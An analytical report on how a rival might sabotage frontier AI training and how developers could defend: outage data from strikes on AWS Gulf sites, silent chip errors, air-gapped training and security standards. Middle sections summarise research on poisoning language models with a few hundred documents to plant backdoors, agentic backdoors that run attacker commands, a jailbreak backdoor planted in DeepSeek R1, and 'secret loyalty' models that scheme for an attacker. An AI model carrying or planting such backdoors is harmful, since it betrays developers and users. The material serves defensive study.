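The crash times are close to what developers report. ByteDance usually detects an obvious failure in about a minute and takes two to 15 minutes to locate it. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pre-training will take, uses average recovery times of 141 to 307 seconds, depending on how much of the system has to restart. If each crash delayed a run by 50 minutes, a saboteur would need to cause more than 5,000 crashes to delay it by six months.

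A hidden fault does much more damage because the developer continues useless training. The repair could plausibly take three days. At Meta, 37 interruptions in the 32,000-accelerator job came from numerical errors, which engineers traced to seven machines after investigations that took several hours to several days. In the invented case, the developer's habits matter as much as the saboteur's skill, because throwing away old checkpoints more than doubles the setback.

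Even a hidden fault has limited effect if the developer finds it before the run ends. Clancy and Naugle, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, give training times for 13 notable models from 2025. The median was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and the longest was 3,240 hours, or 135 days. A developer that lost everything on the last day of a 135-day run, including every checkpoint, would need four and a half months to repeat it, plus the time for repairs. The delay would exceed the six months that Delaney treats as significant only if repairs took more than six weeks. The sample is small, however, and developers don't publish training times for many of their largest runs. A fault could also set the developer back further if nobody noticed it until the company was using the finished model.

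A lost run may set the wider programme back by less than the time lost on the run itself. While engineers look for the fault, the company can use its accelerators to run experiments or refine an earlier model, and its researchers can keep working. The programme loses the full time only if all its other work has to wait for that model.

The wrecked site is the only case in the table with a setback of more than six months, and only when the owner has nowhere else to train. The one-year figure is a guess, longer than repairs to Amazon's Gulf sites have taken so far but shorter than the time needed to build a replacement. If the owner has a spare site with half as many accelerators, the last 30 days of training take 60, and the setback rises from three weeks to about seven. The run would also presumably displace other useful work at that site. The effect of losing a single building therefore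 depends heavily on how easily the developer could move its work to another company or site, which is a separate question.

If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the expected setback is six months without spare capacity and about ten days with an equal site available. The chance of success is a guess, and averages can also mislead planners. A 10% chance of a one-year delay has the same expected setback as a certain delay of about five weeks, but only the one-year delay might change who is ahead if the rival has a four-month lead.

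### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence of how long a damaged site stays out of use comes from Iran's attacks on the Gulf sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said that the first strikes, in March 2026, damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage (Kelvin Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press, 2026).

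The damaged computers may have been a small part of the problem. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account of an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained, says the more badly damaged site in Dubai had 14 racks of servers out of action and another five affected. That is a small number for a large data centre, but the cooling had failed, there was water inside and the structure needed repair, so AWS could not simply install new servers. The account is second-hand, and it says one of the two Emirati sites was hit only indirectly, whereas AWS said publicly that drones had struck both directly.

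AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a local fire or power cut should affect only one, but all lie within 100 kilometres of one another. This protection failed when the attacks damaged several zones. The Bahrain region went completely offline in April, after drones disrupted a second zone there. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted in the Emirates at the end of April.

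According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), AWS had by September given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved, as AWS had advised them to do since March, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. One customer, Careem, moved its services to another region overnight and reported a full recovery the next day, according to the Czech account.

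The latest account, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (26 October 2026), reports that AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates more than seven months after the first strikes. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there may well last a year.

These were overt attacks on cloud sites, and there is no report that they interrupted a frontier training run. The sites were also in a war zone, where new attacks interrupted repairs and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it harder to bring in heavy equipment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini data centre, which Iranian state media claimed had been destroyed. In peacetime, a company would probably repair a single site in Indiana or Inner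 Mongolia faster. But a missile attack on the United States or China would probably lead to war, so the Gulf may be a fair guide to conditions after an overt strike.

An AI developer would have an advantage over Amazon's customers because it could keep copies of its checkpoints in other countries and lose almost no data. But its work would be harder to relocate than Careem's, which could run on ordinary cloud servers elsewhere. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected accelerators, and few places have that many free.

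Iran's attacks put Amazon's sites out of use for many months. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without a general stoppage, although insurance has become much more expensive. The clearest effect on the region's AI plans so far is that the Emirates may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus over several parts of the country.

### How large the sites are

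The eleven frontier data centres that Clancy and Naugle examine each draw between 189 and 751 megawatts and cost between $6 billion and $24 billion. Ten are in the United States, and the other is Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, China, which draws 474 megawatts and cost about $15 billion. Clancy and Naugle estimate from standard rack sizes that the sites range from about 7,000 to 55,000 square metres of floor space. Their power and cost figures come from Epoch AI, so they do not independently confirm Epoch's estimates.

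The list was out of date within months. It puts xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 279 megawatts, but Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts it at about 946 megawatts, making it the largest AI data centre in operation. A saboteur who planned in early 2026 to disable most of a country's capacity would have had much more to disable by the autumn.

The largest site by computing power on the older list is Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, with about 16% of the eleven sites' combined total. Losing it would set Meta back severely, and replacing it would cost about $20 billion. A national government could afford that, and much of the country's other capacity would still be running. The government's main difficulty would be the time needed to rebuild or to bring the remaining sites together on one project.

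### Would building underground help?

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that putting data centres underground to protect them from missiles is impractical. They say construction could take "three to five times longer than standard datacenter builds", which would add several years and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect serious problems with cooling and later expansion, and point out that an underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

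They cite no source for the multiple. If an ordinary building takes two years, the multiple implies six to ten years for an underground one. That may be right for a new cavern large enough for the biggest clusters, but it could be too pessimistic for the project as a whole. The owner could order transformers at the start and wait for them during the digging. It might also adapt an existing mine or military tunnel, as some commercial data centres have done on a smaller scale.

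Floor space alone does not rule out an underground site. The largest of Clancy and Naugle's sites would cover about eight football pitches on one level, and some data centres already have several floors. Cooling is a more serious obstacle, because nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat. An underground site drawing 751 megawatts would have to pipe that heat to the surface and bring in power from outside. An enemy could not easily destroy the accelerators, but it could still stop them by damaging the equipment above ground. The owner would then have to replace pumps, cables and transformers, which it could keep in reserve far more cheaply than a second stock of accelerators.

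Some governments evidently think protection may be worth the expense. The Times of Israel, citing Reuters, reports that the Emirates are considering underground and blast-resistant construction for their new AI campus, though no final plan exists. Shelter from drones is easier to build than shelter from the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind.

The claim about construction times matters most if superintelligence is only a few years away. A state that started digging in 2026 and needed six years would have no protected site until 2032, and a rival could threaten its surface sites until then. The extra construction time is a weaker objection if the decisive training runs come after 2032, or if governments start with partial protection such as thicker walls and buried cables.

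## Could a training run be spoiled without its owners noticing?

A developer can lose weeks to hidden faults. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers could introduce such faults deliberately to "quietly degrade the training process", leaving the finished model weaker than it should have been. They argue that this would be easy to hide, because training runs are non-deterministic and their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs. A developer with a disappointing model might blame its own design choices and never look for an intruder.

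### Is training too unpredictable to check?

Training is non-deterministic if two identical runs give slightly different numbers. This can happen because thousands of processors add up results in a varying order, rounding as they go. But two runs can differ in their last digits and still produce equally good models, so non-determinism alone does little to hide sabotage.

Developers can remove much of the random variation in training. They follow a run mainly through its loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting the training data. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers, after changing the training software, sometimes rewind a run several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, fixed the order of operations in their software, and all 15 of their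 healthy machines then gave identical results. A whole frontier run is harder to reproduce. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, warn that auditors who cannot repeat a run may struggle to rule out sabotage.

Developers can predict a model's final loss fairly well by training a series of small models, measuring how the loss falls as computation increases, and extending the curve. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, although it found some skills harder to forecast.

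The forecast has to be precise, because loss falls slowly. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 implies that a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) would have a loss only about 2% higher if it were trained with a third of the planned computation. If sabotage made a 90-day run achieve only what 30 days of normal training would have, the developer would waste 60 days and see that same 2% difference from the forecast. If the fault stayed in the training software for three such runs, it would waste six months. A developer that can forecast loss to within a fraction of a percent should notice long before that, but one with a looser forecast might not.

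The forecast could also be wrong. If a saboteur had tampered with software or data that the small runs shared, those runs would do worse too, and the forecast might match the spoiled result. A new training method has no earlier results for comparison. Developers have less experience forecasting the results of reinforcement learning than those of pre-training.

Frequent software changes help hide sabotage. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 accelerators that took 28 separate runs in ten days because engineers or faults kept interrupting it. Across ByteDance, engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. When something goes wrong just after a change, they find it hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused it. They might well see that a run was going badly and still spend weeks fixing the wrong thing.

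### A weaker model, an unreliable model and a backdoor

A saboteur could make a model worse at everything, make it unreliable at one kind of task, or give it a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a cue. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the cue its trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks by difficulty. They expect developers to detect reduced capability fairly easily, through performance monitoring and standard tests. A consistent political bias is also easy to find, because testers can keep asking about sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive during testing. The most difficult attack would create a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne believe current models cannot do this but may soon be able to.

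They leave out bugs planted in the training software to slow development, although they call such attacks "quite plausible". These attacks resemble the covert degradation that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, so the ranking does not show how easily a developer would notice it.

Sabotage delays a rival directly only if it makes the model less capable. A model with a backdoor can be finished on time and work well until someone activates the backdoor. The delay would come later, if the company discovered the backdoor and stopped trusting work the model had already done. In a hypothetical scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, companies use a poisoned coding model for nine months before anyone finds out, and then have to rewrite much of their software. A company that used such a model for its own AI research could face the same problem.

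### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model misbehaves or performs worse. Earlier researchers assumed an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

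Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data, to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of its training data.

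The same pattern held when the team used a different family of models and a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. There, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. But further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether any of its pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

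In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The poisoned data planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. The backdoor survived the clean training in the largest model, where at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 93% of test prompts. The figure was 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest. With another kind of trigger, even the largest model reached only about 10%.

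These models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%. The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. Complex backdoors therefore seem possible but much less reliable with so little poisoned data.

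An outsider has already planted a backdoor in a widely used model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safeguards. The backdoor changed what R1 would agree to do but did not make it less capable.

An outsider cannot choose which documents a developer will collect or keep, so Banerjee and Aarne compare this kind of poisoning to "spray and pray". Filtering makes it harder but may not prevent it. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. By Souly and colleagues' figures, that is about 420 million tokens, or only 0.004% of a ten-trillion-token dataset. A stricter filter would also discard useful text. Most post-training data comes from private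 sources, so poisoning it would usually require an insider.

### Could a little poison weaken the whole model?

A backdoor needs little poisoned data partly because its trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so training on clean data does little to remove the response. A few hundred bad documents are unlikely to damage a model's general ability, because it learns grammar, arithmetic and coding from a vast number of correct examples.

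Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured overall damage directly. They trained matching models with and without poison and compared how well they predicted clean text. Their measure, perplexity, rises as predictions get worse. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data than the backdoor studies did because they were looking for general damage.

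Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning 1% of the data raises perplexity by 10%. If damage is proportional to the poisoned share, poisoning 0.00016% would raise perplexity by only 0.0016%. If damage is proportional to the square root of the share, the increase is still only about 0.13%. In a ten-trillion-token dataset, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, more than 200,000 times the amount in 250 documents. An attacker would find it much harder to plant that much unnoticed.

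The measured constants vary with model size and change during training, so nobody can simply extend the curve to a frontier model. But the experiments provide no evidence that a few hundred documents could make a large model generally weaker.

Damage to one kind of task falls between these cases. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on data that included poisoned examples for particular tasks. With 1% poison, scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point and never by more than 3.4 points, and some rose slightly. Regular capability tests would therefore catch a model that was much weaker overall, but could easily miss one that failed at a few tasks.

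A saboteur who wants to delay a rival would have difficulty hiding the damage, because developers test most thoroughly the skills they care about most, such as programming and AI research. Damage to an obscure skill might go unnoticed, but it would hardly slow the programme. The most promising target would be an important skill that existing tests measure badly, such as judgement in long research projects. Even then, researchers who used the model every day might notice its poor advice.

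### What happens when chips give wrong answers?

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) defines silent data corruption as "computation that completes and is wrong". The chip reports no error, so the program continues with the wrong result. Google has traced some cases to manufacturing defects in processors. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent these errors, because it protects stored numbers and they occur during calculation.

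These faults are rare in a single machine but common in a large cluster. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in its Llama 3 run to silent corruption, about one every nine days, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini model. Both figures date from 2024 and include only what the companies detected. ByteDance recorded 148 cases in three months in which a calculation produced an invalid value, but faulty data and software can also cause these.

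Ma and colleagues tested how much harm such faults do by training the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. The loss curves were almost identical, even though the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One machine made errors throughout training without any visible effect on its loss.

The hidden errors mostly did little harm, so they don't confirm that a run can be spoiled without anyone noticing. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on the faulty machines, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine. Their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. The exception was serious but obvious. On one machine, the loss jumped suddenly near the end of one task, and its model got every test question wrong.

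A saboteur who chose where errors occur might still do more damage than accidental faults would suggest. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, introduced errors into different parts of the training calculation and found that errors in some places caused lasting damage, while errors in others mattered much less. Their extra checks kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also limited the damage by flagging suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step. Neither team tested models much larger than a billion parameters, or tested its defences against an attacker who knew about them.

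Operators already look for silent faults because these faults waste expensive training time. The cloud company that supplied Ma and colleagues' machines runs a small training job on each new machine and compares the results with known correct answers. It tests machines again when customers return them. Even so, some of the 15 machines passed at first and began to fail only after customers had used them for training. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines causing an intermittent error.

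Checking calculations during a run is harder. Operators can use checksums, short sums that should agree if a larger calculation is correct, but rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on working chips. Operators must therefore allow some disagreement, and allowing enough to avoid false alarms can hide real faults. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably catch the errors on their machines. They suggest using spare machines to repeat a different part of the calculation at each step and compare the results. Google used its spare machines in a similar way when training Gemini.

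Repeating calculations on spare machines works well against a single bad chip, but it could miss brief errors in work the spare machines didn't check. It also fails if every machine runs the same corrupted software, which is evidently why fast16 was designed to spread through a whole facility. A developer can reduce that risk by repeating some work on separate hardware with independently maintained software. This costs more, and the comparison has to allow for larger rounding differences.

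### Finding the cause

A developer that suspects its data has been poisoned needs to know where each document came from, when it was collected and how the company changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records in storage that nobody can alter. Engineers could then find and remove every document from a suspicious source. But an accurate record does not show that a document is harmless, because an attacker can publish poisoned text on an ordinary website. Banerjee and Aarne also know of no technique that detects some of the newest forms of disguised poisoned data.

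Direct changes to the weights are easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne say that adding random noise to them sharply raises the loss, which engineers can see by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints. Digital signatures can reveal whether someone has replaced a saved model, but they are less useful during training because the weights change at every step. The company could record each update along with the data that produced it, but for a frontier model the records would take up an enormous amount of storage.

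Restarting from an earlier checkpoint can repair a run and also help engineers find the fault. If the run recovers on different machines, the original hardware was probably at fault. If it recovers only with older software, engineers can concentrate on recent software changes. If the problem returns each time, they have to examine the data and code that all the attempts share.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint may fail if the oldest one already contains the damage, or if the fault is too subtle to show up in a short test. Restarting also doesn't remove poisoned documents from the dataset, so the model may learn the same backdoor again. Testing several explanations takes accelerators away from the main run. A developer under pressure to catch up might therefore restart before finding the cause, and lose weeks again to the same fault.

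## Can frontier training be done on a network cut off from the outside?

Many of the attacks described so far depend on reaching a developer's machines from outside, or on tampering with the software and data it imports. A developer could make both harder by disconnecting its training site from the internet. Governments already keep their most secret computers on separate networks. But frontier AI needs a steady flow of data, code, spare parts and people, and some stages of the work involve live contact with the outside world.

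### Air gaps and weaker kinds of isolation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are "not connected physically" and exchange data "only manually, under human control". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is part of a discussion of this wording among people who set rules for websites' security certificates. One of them had proposed adding "or wirelessly", a sensible addition, since two computers linked by Wi-Fi have no cable between them.

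Weaker kinds of isolation let some traffic through automatically. A firewall, as NIST defines it, controls traffic between networks with different levels of security, typically by blocking whatever its rules forbid. NIST uses the broader term *controlled interface* for any boundary that enforces a security policy on information passing between connected systems.

NIST's *Data Diode* defines a stricter device that lets data travel in only one direction. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* describes hardware that is physically unable to send anything back, combined with software that imitates the servers and devices programs expect at the other end.

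A one-way link can protect against theft or sabotage, depending on its direction. An inward link lets a training site receive data, but a thief cannot use it to send the weights out. Malicious files can still come in, although whoever planted them would get no reply. An outward link lets engineers elsewhere monitor the site's temperature or progress and gives a saboteur no route in, but it could leak secrets. A developer worried mainly about sabotage therefore gains most from controlling what comes in.

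### Carrying the data in by hand

Pre-training is the easiest stage to isolate, because the developer can collect the data beforehand. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 120 terabytes. That fits on one of the largest solid-state drives on sale, and a machine reading five gigabytes a second would copy it in under seven hours. The table gives rough sizes for other things that might have to cross an air gap.

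| What crosses | Assumption | Size | Practical by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for pre-training | 30 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 120 terabytes | Yes |
| Video for pre-training | 10 million hours at 1 megabit per second | 4,500 terabytes | Yes, on about 38 large drives |
| Finished weights | 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | Yes |
| Full checkpoint of the same model | 12 to 16 bytes per weight | 12 to 16 terabytes | Yes |
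| Web pages for one reinforcement learning task | 100 pages at 2 megabytes | 0.0002 terabytes | No, because each request depends on the last reply |

Engineers have already carried data on hard drives for other reasons. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data. Their company had rented servers in Malaysia to get around American limits on chip exports, and it planned to bring the finished model home.

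Checking the data takes far more effort than carrying it. Thirty trillion tokens is about 22 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need some 750,000 years to get through them. If software picked out one token in 10,000 for a human to check, about 75 people could do the work in a year, provided the software picked the right ones.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sites that the most capable states might attack, would require all incoming data to stay in a separate staging area until it passed automatic screening. People would review all or a sample of what the software flagged. According to the draft, even the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple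 backdoor in a model, and that many could enter on a hand-carried drive as easily as over a cable.

### Code, repairs and staff

An isolated site also needs software updates. TechTarget's *air gapping* notes that administrators have to download them elsewhere and install them by hand. If administrators fall behind, the isolated machines keep flaws that everyone else has fixed.

The developer's own code changes much faster than the software it imports. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs more than 100 times a day for changes to code or data. If engineers work inside the isolated network, most of these changes never have to cross its boundary. The isolated area therefore has to include offices as well as the data centre, or the engineers have to move to the data centre.

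Repairs bring people and parts into the site every day. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated for 100,000 accelerators, something would break 80 times a day. If a quarter of those failures needed a technician, staff would make 20 repair visits daily. Each replacement part could carry tampered hardware or firmware, the low-level software built into a device. The site can't simply return a broken storage drive to its maker, because the drive might contain part of the model. Keeping a large stock of inspected spares on site would reduce the traffic but would mean buying some equipment early.

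### Live tools in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because models increasingly learn by using tools. Programming tasks can stay inside the network, where the model writes code, a local machine runs it, and other software checks the result. But tasks such as searching the web or ordering from an online shop normally need live replies from computers outside the network.

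Suppose a training task takes 100 web requests, made one after another. If each reply takes a second, the model waits less than two minutes in total. If staff carried requests and replies across an air gap twice a day, the task would take about 50 days. A developer may need millions of attempts at such tasks.

The developer can get around this by bringing copies of web pages and imitations of online systems into the network. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, regularly publishes collections of more than two billion pages, and each collection is around 400 terabytes before compression. An isolated model could search one of these collections, and engineers could build imitation shops, email systems and company databases for it to practise on. But the copies would go out of date, and the imitations would lack many of the quirks of real websites. A model trained only on them would probably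 be less reliable on live sites, though it is hard to say by how much.

This weakness may matter least for the work that most worries advocates of MAIM. AI research consists largely of reading papers, writing code and running experiments, all of which can be done on an isolated network with enough accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. A programme could therefore become easier to isolate at about the time its rivals had most reason to sabotage it.

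### Serving customers

Customers' requests have to reach a model quickly, and its answers have to get back to them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, management and outside access. The access zone contains a gateway that filters requests and passes them to the right servers. It also contains machines that move large datasets in and out, which an air gap is meant to prevent.

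A developer could train a model on an isolated network and then carry a copy to a connected site to serve customers. Sabotage of the connected site would interrupt the service without spoiling the training run. But thieves could try to steal the copy, and customers could use its answers for distillation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists distillation among the attacks specific to AI.

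Protecting a training run from sabotage is therefore less restrictive than keeping the resulting model secret. A state that cared only about sabotage could let its companies keep selling access to finished models, but one that also wanted secrecy would have to isolate every copy, which would rule out most customers. Thiergart, one of the leaders of the work on the draft standard, treats it as an open question in the talk *Security* (2025) whether a developer could keep serving a model at all at the highest level of security.

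### RAND's five levels

The levels come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks developers by the strongest attacker they could probably keep from stealing their weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND researchers identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers.

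| Level | Attacker | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

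Sabotage of a project that a great power considered a threat to its survival would belong at Level 5. But the scale was designed for theft, so a developer could score well on it and still be vulnerable to some kinds of sabotage. Limits on outgoing data, for example, don't stop poisoned documents from coming in.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group of security specialists, many of them from AI companies and government. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, American developers will be able to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, dated March 2026, focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip designs.

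Under the draft, a developer would do all its most sensitive work on a network with no external connections. The network could link several data centres and offices, including one in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line would pass through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure this would protect long-distance lines against a hostile state.

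Inside this network, the weights would be stored in small "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, would happen there. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could write or edit code inside one. Experiments designed by AI models would run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

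These rules would slow down engineers who are used to making quick changes. If 14 of the 28 runs in ByteDance's ten-day job had begun with a code change, and each change had waited four hours for testing and signing, the job would have lost 56 hours, or more than two days. Automatic testing could shorten the wait, but it would have to be good enough to catch a deliberate fault.

Hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave an enclave. The draft gives no figure, but the principle is simple:

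maximum rate = size of the weights ÷ time a theft should take

For the theft of two terabytes of weights to take a year, outgoing data must be limited to about 63 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that allows nearly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens per second. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size might finish in three months, so a cautious developer would set a lower limit.

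A few hundred AI researchers working at full speed might be very useful to a developer, but the same limit would make a large public service impossible. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its interface for programmers handled six billion tokens a minute, or 100 million a second, counting both requests and replies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to run more copies within the limit, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the output, removing it would allow ten times as many copies to work.

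The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but code enters and answers leave them automatically, so by NIST's definitions their boundary is a controlled interface. The real air gap is between the whole isolated network and the rest of the world.

Very large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which would make it difficult to spread one training run over several buildings. This would be a problem for a country hoping to protect itself by dispersing its sites.

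Some of the equipment in the design does not exist yet. The draft calls for accelerators that protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia does not claim that it withstands physical attack. Chip designers would need years to change this, so a government that chose isolation in 2026 would start with accelerators that do not meet this requirement.

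### Gaps in existing standards

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that no established standards or guidelines exist specifically for securing AI data centres, so developers that want to isolate a site have none to follow. Their draft contains a threat analysis and basic recommendations. It suggests that some high-security sites limit the rate of data passing through their gateways, and it mentions "sometimes physical air-gapping" as a way to keep training data clean and legally compliant. It does not explain how to build or run an isolated site.

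The NIST draft also covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, staff, suppliers and the systems that control power and cooling to a related project. This is a large omission for protection against sabotage, because an intruder could stop training on an isolated network by shutting down the cooling through an overlooked maintenance connection.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines whether the most widely used security standards suit a site that one company owns and uses only for training. It finds that those standards were mostly written on the assumption that the danger lay in traffic entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic runs between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection tools. An air gap controls the outer boundary but would not help anyone notice an intruder already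 inside.

Two of its other findings concern sabotage. Each server has a small separate processor that lets administrators restart it or change its basic software remotely. An attacker who took over the network linking these processors could damage much of the cluster at once. Checkpoints are also vulnerable, because existing standards don't adequately cover protecting them from tampering. The Foundation recommends treating both as among the site's most sensitive systems.

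It proposes adapting an existing NIST catalogue of security controls rather than starting again. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach a month later, and their draft fills some of the gaps, especially on buildings and staff. The draft is still a proposal, and they expect to revise it considerably.

### Large isolated systems that already exist

American intelligence agencies have used commercial cloud computing on isolated networks for more than a decade. The CIA signed a contract with Amazon worth about $600 million in 2013, and Amazon opened its first Top Secret cloud region the following year. In 2022 the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts together worth up to $9 billion for cloud services, including services for classified work. These arrangements show that companies can staff, update and repair large isolated data centres for years.

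Advanced AI models now run on some of these networks. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had, after 18 months of work, put GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud with no internet connection. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. The model could read the files they gave it but did not learn from them. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that American agencies were using special versions of its Claude models on classified networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory arranged to run an OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia accelerators, and planned to move the machine to a classified network.

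Running a model on an isolated network is much easier than training one there. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, and a single modern rack of 72 accelerators has several times that much fast memory. Staff can carry the weights in once and leave them unchanged for months. Training needs far more accelerators in constant use, as well as new data, new code and engineers who can step in when something breaks. Microsoft's success in running GPT-4 on an isolated network is therefore weak evidence that it could have trained GPT-4 there.

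El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a closer comparison. It has 44,544 accelerators, nearly three times as many as Meta used to pre-train its largest Llama 3 model. It cost about $600 million and draws about 30 megawatts. Since 2025 the laboratory has used it for classified work, mainly simulations of nuclear weapons. A government laboratory can evidently operate a machine big enough for a 2024 frontier training run on a classified network.

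Frontier sites have since become much larger. Project Rainier, in Indiana, draws 25 times as much power as El Capitan. Simulations are also easier to isolate than AI training, because physicists run well-tested programs and don't need to import trillions of words or let the machine browse the web.

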